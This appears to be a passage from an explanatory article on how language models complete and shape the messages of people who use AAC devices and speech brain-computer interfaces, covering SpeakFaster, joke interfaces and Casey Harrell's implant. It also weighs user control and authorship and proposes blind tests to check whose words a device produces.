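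Nineteen people who typed by hand on a phone pressed far fewer keys with SpeakFaster but were no faster overall. They typed about 13% faster when copying a script and about 10% slower when composing their own replies. Reading and choosing a suggested sentence took them three to six times as long as pressing a key. The system therefore mainly helps people for whom each keystroke is slow.

Other programs need even less from the user. Weinberg and colleagues describe KWickChat, which writes whole replies from keywords. From "tea" and "later", such a program might write "I'd love some tea later, thank you" or "Can we talk about it over tea later?" The user gave only a topic, so the model chose the request, the tone and how polite to be.

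### One abbreviation, several sentences

Suppose a user types "idwt". The letters fit "I do want tea", "I don't want tea" and "I don't want that", among many other sentences. Like two cups that a decoder cannot tell apart, these sentences all produce the same signal, so only the context can change which one is most likely. If these were the only candidates, the probabilities might look like this:

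| Sentence | No context | Someone has asked "Tea?" | A carer has brought soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| I don't want that | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| I don't want tea | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| I do want tea | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

A user who wants tea with the soup will find "I don't want that" at the top of the list. Typing another letter may not help, because "don't" also starts with "do". The user has to notice that two of the suggestions mean the opposite of what they want and choose the third.

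Lacosse and colleagues tested how far context can resolve such ambiguities. They reduced each word to its first letter, apart from ten very common words such as "the" and "not", and had Google's Gemini 3 Pro propose five expansions of each sentence. In one test, the sentences came from imaginary scenes that a program had generated. When the model also received the objects in the scene and the speaker's emotion and purpose, at least one proposal had the right meaning 88% of the time, about twice as often as without context. For the opening lines of conversations that people had written about photographs, the best result was 73%.

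These figures overstate how often users would get their own words. Another language model judged whether the meaning matched, so a paraphrase could count as correct. No AAC user took part, and the test data supplied the speaker's emotion, which a real device would have to request or infer. If it wrongly inferred annoyance, it would favour sentences that sounded annoyed.

Lacosse and colleagues also tried *activation steering*, which changes the numbers inside a language model instead of its written instructions. They ran a smaller model with and without the context and recorded its internal activity just before it began to write. They then used the difference to push the model toward what it would have written with the context:

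steering = activity with context − activity without context

new activity = activity without context + strength × steering

For emotion and purpose, this worked about as well as written instructions when the team applied it in the model's early layers. Written instructions worked well for naming the objects in a scene. They also have an advantage for authorship, because a user can read "the speaker is annoyed" and delete it, but nobody can check a list of several thousand numbers in the middle of a conversation.

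### The price of a correction

Cai and colleagues give an example of a near-miss. The user wants to say "I saw him play in the bedroom", and the closest suggestion is "I saw him play in the backyard". Accepting it takes one action, pressing the button that speaks the sentence. Correcting it from the list of alternatives takes four actions, because the user has to select the sentence, select "backyard", pick "bedroom" and then press the button.

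The table shows how long each choice takes, excluding the time to read the options. It assumes each action takes half a second for someone typing on a phone and four seconds for someone typing by gaze, which are roughly the intervals between keystrokes that Cai and colleagues measured.

| What the user does | Actions | Phone | Eye gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts "backyard" | 1 | 0.5 s | 4 s |
| Picks "bedroom" from the list | 4 | 2 s | 16 s |
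| Goes back to the initials and spells "bedr" | 7 | 3.5 s | 28 s |
| Finds no "bedroom" in the list and types it | 10 | 5 s | 40 s |

Suppose a phone user and a gaze user both mind the wrong word as much as a ten-second delay. The phone user will correct it from the list, because that takes only 1.5 seconds longer than accepting it. The gaze user will end up saying the wrong word, despite minding it just as much, because correcting it takes 12 seconds longer.

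Corrections can easily take longer than this. When the first man with ALS looked for a replacement word in free conversation, the list contained the one he wanted only 21% of the time. While he is making a correction, the other person may change the subject.

This pressure is hard to detect in the usual statistics. In free conversation, that man completed two thirds of his sentences from the initials alone. Some may have been exactly what he meant and others near-misses he accepted, but both count as successes in that figure. If a program learns from the sentences he accepted, it will treat "backyard" as an example of how he talks.

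Frisch and colleagues suggest that tired users may accept longer predictions more readily, so a device could offer longer predictions more often as the user tires. That would save effort, but the device would supply most of the wording when the user was least able to change it. They also suggest giving the language model less influence when the user makes many corrections. This is sensible for people who correct mistakes, but it doesn't help a user who has given up correcting them.

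The obvious remedy is to make corrections easier. A program could highlight the word most likely to be wrong and show two alternatives beside it, so that the user could change "backyard" to "bedroom" and speak the sentence in two actions. A "roughly what I mean" button would also help, because it would let the user warn the listener not to rely on the exact words, with no more effort than accepting the sentence.

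### Jokes under time pressure

AAC users have mixed feelings about suggested sentences. In *The less I type, the better* (Valencia, Cave and colleagues, 2023), 12 AAC users tried a language model that extended short replies, answered questions about their lives and wrote requests for help. They thought it could save them time and effort, but wanted the phrases to reflect their own style. *Let's look before we leap*, a paper from the communication app maker AssistiveWare, notes the further worry that other people will judge AAC users unfairly over who wrote their words.

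Speed matters most when a remark has to be made immediately to be worth making. Weinberg, Kadoma and colleagues (2024) studied jokes for this reason in *Why So Serious?*. They interviewed seven AAC users, six of whom said that the moment for a funny remark passes quickly and that they always feel behind. But four of the seven cared more about expressing themselves well than about timing.

Five of them then tried four interfaces in staged conversations with a researcher. In one, the user selected earlier remarks to joke about, and in two others the user selected keywords. The fourth automatically generated a joke from the last few sentences, and the user could speak it, edit it or request another.

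Four people tried the automatic interface, and two of them liked it best because it was simple. When the researcher asked one of these two for her opinion of pineapple on pizza, she let the program answer with a joke. She later told the team, "It matched my intentions and also influenced it". A third participant requested new jokes at least 24 times, used three after editing them, and otherwise typed their own. The fourth ignored the suggestions, possibly because his gaze keyboard covered them.

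Weinberg and colleagues conclude that AAC users will give up some control for speed when timing is critical. The study supports this for some people and for jokes, but two out of four people is a very small basis for a general rule. Simplicity may have mattered more than speed, since the woman who let the program answer could not operate the interface herself and had to tell a researcher what to click. The interface that gave users the most control let them choose earlier remarks, and it gave the best match with what they meant. However, the two participants with the poorest signals, who used a joystick and eye gaze, had trouble scrolling to those remarks.

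### One man's speech over ten months

A model that has learned how a user talks should produce fewer near-misses. *I, Robot?*, by Weinberg and colleagues, describes such a model, which the lead author built for himself. For seven months he typed everything he said in person into an app, which stored 19,764 messages. The team cut each message off after every word and trained GPT-4.1 mini to supply the rest, so that "hello," should lead to "how are you?" He then used the model for three months.

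Because of the recording, he was avoiding swear words, gossip and dark jokes within two weeks, without having decided to. He once went back to his old notes app to complain about a neighbour without leaving a record. Before training, the team also removed 269 messages with a filter for offensive language, partly because he did not trust the model to judge when such remarks were appropriate. The model therefore learned from messages that were more polite than his usual ones.

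The model still captured parts of his identity that ordinary text prediction misses. He grew up in Argentina and often mixes Spanish and English. The model did the same and used Argentine slang. In one message about his research, he typed only 8 of the 25 words. In another case, the model finished a description of a study with a phrase he had not planned to say but accepted because it was accurate. He felt this gave him more control because he could say more with less effort. He also noticed that the model steered conversations toward familiar subjects.

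He accepted suggestions in only 153 of 6,564 messages, or 2.3%. In 114 of those, he accepted every suggested word, which the paper treats as a sign that the model matched his intentions well. That figure leaves out the suggestions he ignored. During two hours at an airport, for example, he rejected all 130 suggestions.

The model's suggestions could reveal private information even if he never accepted them. He usually talks by showing people his phone, so they could read the suggestions before he had decided whether to use them. After he had typed a couple of words about his family history, the model filled in details that he had mentioned only once or twice in seven months. When he was introducing himself at work, its suggestions included his religious background. One friend told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me". A display that only he could see would have prevented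 the leaks, but people could no longer have read along as he typed.

This is one man's experience with a system he had helped design. He types at about 31 words a minute and could dismiss a suggestion by continuing to type, so he had little reason to accept one that wasn't quite what he meant. A person typing by gaze might accept far more than 2.3%. The self-censorship seems more likely to apply to others, since anyone who can speak only through a device that records them has the same reason to be careful.

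### Speech sounds and likely words

In a speech BCI, a language model fills gaps in brain signals rather than between typed letters. Every 80 milliseconds, the decoder in Card and colleagues' system estimates which of 39 English speech sounds the user is trying to make, or whether he is silent. A language model, in effect the prior in Bayes' rule, then searches a 125,000-word vocabulary for likely word sequences that fit these sounds. When he finishes a sentence, a larger model ranks the candidates again, so words already on the screen may change.

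Suppose the user tries to say "Please bring the key". The decoder gives odds of three to two for "key" over "tea". The language model gives "tea" four times the probability of "key" in that sentence. The combined odds are 4 × 2/3, or about 2.7 to one, in favour of "tea", so the screen shows "Please bring the tea". The decoder had the right word, but the language model changed it to a more common request.

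The language model is usually right. It turns uncertain sounds into sentences, and without it the user would have to correct many more words. *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs* (van Stuijvenberg, Samlal and colleagues, 2024) describes an argument that language models therefore help users say what they intend. That argument is persuasive for ordinary sentences, but the remaining errors will tend to be plausible, so a listener has no reason to question them.

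The home-use results, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, show how the man with implanted electrodes dealt with such errors. *Brain Implant Lets Man With Severe Paralysis Speak in His Own Voice* (Cassella, 2026) identifies him as Casey Harrell. The implant let him communicate at 56 words a minute, up from about six when he typed with a head-controlled mouse. He "spoke" 183,060 sentences, and the screen showed each one before he decided whether to have the device read it aloud.

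| Harrell's rating | Share of sentences |
|---|---|
| Correct at once | 53.3% |
| Correct after he edited it | 12.9% |
| Mostly correct | 26.1% |
| Incorrect | 7.7% |

For each sentence he corrected, he left about two that he considered only mostly correct. This is partly because he could not edit sentences during the first months. He also judged strictly, and did not count a sentence as fully correct if it said "cats" instead of "cat". But at his speed, repeating or explaining a sentence may often be quicker than editing it, and he seems to have accepted many imperfect sentences for the sake of the conversation. The device's voice resembles the one he had before ALS, so the wrong sentences sound as much like him as the correct ones.

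His ratings also affected later sentences, because the system trained its decoder on the sentences he had marked as correct. If a tired user meant "key" but approved "Please bring the tea", the decoder would learn that the brain activity for "key" meant "tea". Harrell told the team that he pressed the wrong rating less than 1% of the time, but nobody could check this independently.

A language model could also hide a weakening signal. *Longevity of a Brain-Computer Interface for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* (Vansteensel, Leinders and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman who used an earlier implant at home for seven years, until her brain signals declined and her control became unreliable. She operated that system with simple clicks, so failures were easy to notice. In a speech BCI, the sentences might remain fluent while the language model supplied more and more of the words. Harrell's signals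 stayed usable throughout the study, so his results do not show whether this would happen.

In September 2026, the company Paradromics announced that the first person with its fully implanted device had used it for free conversation. She is in her sixties and has a motor neuron disease that makes her speech hard to understand. Her first freely chosen sentence was "Okay, I have a lot to say", and she later talked to her grandchildren by phone. According to the company, the device decoded that sentence and another one without errors. The announcement gives no overall error rate, and two sentences chosen by the company are not enough to estimate one. Because she can still speak a little and her husband often understands her, researchers could compare what he hears with what the device produces.

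### Whether to speak and how to say it

Ethicists who write about speech BCIs distinguish two kinds of control. *Executory control* is control over whether the device speaks and broadly what it says. *Guidance control* is the ability to continuously shape how it says it in detail. The distinction is just as useful for typed communication.

| Device | Whether it speaks | How it words the message |
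|---|---|---|
| Typing letter by letter | The user presses a button | The user chooses every letter |
| SpeakFaster | The user presses a button | The user gives initials and can replace words |
| Automatic jokes | The user presses a button | The model writes the joke, and the user can edit it |
| Harrell's speech BCI | The decoder detects attempts to speak, and he decides whether to play the sentence aloud | He attempts each sound, the language model selects words, and he can correct them |

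The automatic joke interface gives its user nearly full executory control but very little guidance control. Harrell tries to say every word, so he guides his sentences in much more detail than someone who types initials. Executory control is more of a problem with his device, because it is always monitoring for speech. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues point out that the part of the brain these devices record from is also active when people listen, so a decoder could mistake what a user hears for something they want to say. Having the user approve the text before the device speaks it prevents such an error from reaching a listener. The password described earlier does the same for devices that decode imagined speech.

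Guidance control takes time. Freudenburg, Berezutskaya and Herbert (2024), in *The ethics of speech ownership in the context of neural control*, suggest that the right balance between control and speed depends on what the user is doing. Exact meaning matters more than speed when someone is describing a pain or asking for medicine, while fluency may matter more in a chat with friends. They also mention letting users choose between formal and informal language models, which would give them some control over wording without extra work on every sentence.

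Most people do not plan their exact words before they speak, so requiring the output to match a sentence the user already had in mind may be too strict. Some ethicists therefore ask whether the user sufficiently endorses the result. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues imagine a user who reads a near-miss and thinks, "Yes, I guess that's what I meant!" Speakers without disabilities also accept near-misses when someone else finishes their sentence.

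The weakness of this standard is that endorsement depends on how much effort it takes to refuse. The gaze user who accepts "backyard" may think it close enough, or may not want to spend another 12 seconds. Accepting a sentence is good evidence of agreement only if rejecting it is about as easy.

### Blind tests of authorship

Frisch and colleagues propose several ways to evaluate AI-powered AAC beyond words per minute. Researchers could record when users correct a suggestion and when they settle for one that is close enough. Users could later review their logs and rate how accurate each message was and how much control they had over it. Participants could also try to enter rare words, names or sentences that they expect the system to get wrong. These are good proposals, but a user who has come to accept the model's wording may sincerely remember it as their own and rate it accordingly.

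Helpers can be sincerely wrong about whose words they are helping to produce, as happened with *facilitated communication*. In this method, which spread widely around 1990, a helper supported the hand or arm of a person who could not speak, often someone with autism, while the person pointed to letters. The messages were often fluent and moving, and some accused relatives of sexual abuse. In blind tests, researchers showed the helper and the disabled person different pictures and kept each from seeing the other's. The typed answers named the picture the helper had seen. Most helpers had believed that the words came from the other person.

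Unlike such a helper, a language model does not move the user's hand, and most users can read its suggestions and refuse them. But it also produces fluent messages that fit the situation, so their fluency is poor evidence of who wrote them.

The same test would work for a language model. Researchers would show the user one of ten pictures, give the model a description of a different one, and ask the user to say what they saw. If the user saw a kettle, the model was given a description of a dog, and the message is about a dog, the words came from the model.

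SpeakFaster and Harrell's BCI would probably pass this test, because they have already passed a similar one. When people copied scripted sentences that the model had not received, SpeakFaster got under 3% of the words wrong, about as many as an ordinary phone keyboard. When Harrell read sentences from a screen and tried to say them aloud, his system got more than 99% of the words right. The user must have supplied most of the information in both cases. A system that writes jokes automatically would fail unless the user edited them, since the user otherwise supplies almost nothing.

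Passing would not show whether the model changes what people choose to say. People who copy a sentence know exactly what it should be and have been asked to get it right. In conversation, only the user knows the intended sentence, and even the user may have only a vague idea of it. Testing whether the model influences that choice requires at least three further comparisons.

- *With and without suggestions.* The device would withhold whole-sentence suggestions for a random half of the questions. If a group of users say they like pineapple on pizza 40% of the time without suggestions and 60% with them, the model has shifted about one answer in five.
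- *Cheap and expensive corrections.* Researchers would offer the same near-misses in two versions of the interface, one needing a single extra action to correct a word and the other needing six. If people accept many more near-misses in the second version, they were saving effort and not expressing agreement.
- *Different language models.* Engineers would run the same recorded signals through the system again with another language model, or with one that rates all words as equally likely. In the earlier example, "tea" would then change back to "key", which shows that the language model had supplied that word.

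The last comparison was never possible with facilitated communication, because nobody could replay a conversation with a different helper. A device could make this comparison during use and mark the words that depend most on the language model, so the user knows which ones to check.

Sentence completion is riskiest when a message could change someone's medical care. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues note that people may use speech BCIs to consent to treatment or to decide whether to continue life support, and that even a slight change in wording could put their consent in doubt. For these decisions, a doctor could turn off sentence completion and ask two yes-or-no questions, first "Do you want to continue?" and later "Do you want to stop?" A user who answers yes to both has either been misread or has not understood, and the doctor should ask again.

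Researchers should do most of this testing before a device reaches its users. AAC users already face unfair doubts about whether their words are their own, and requiring each of them to pass a blind test before being believed would make that worse. The developer should have to show that the device conveys what its users mean, even when that is unusual.
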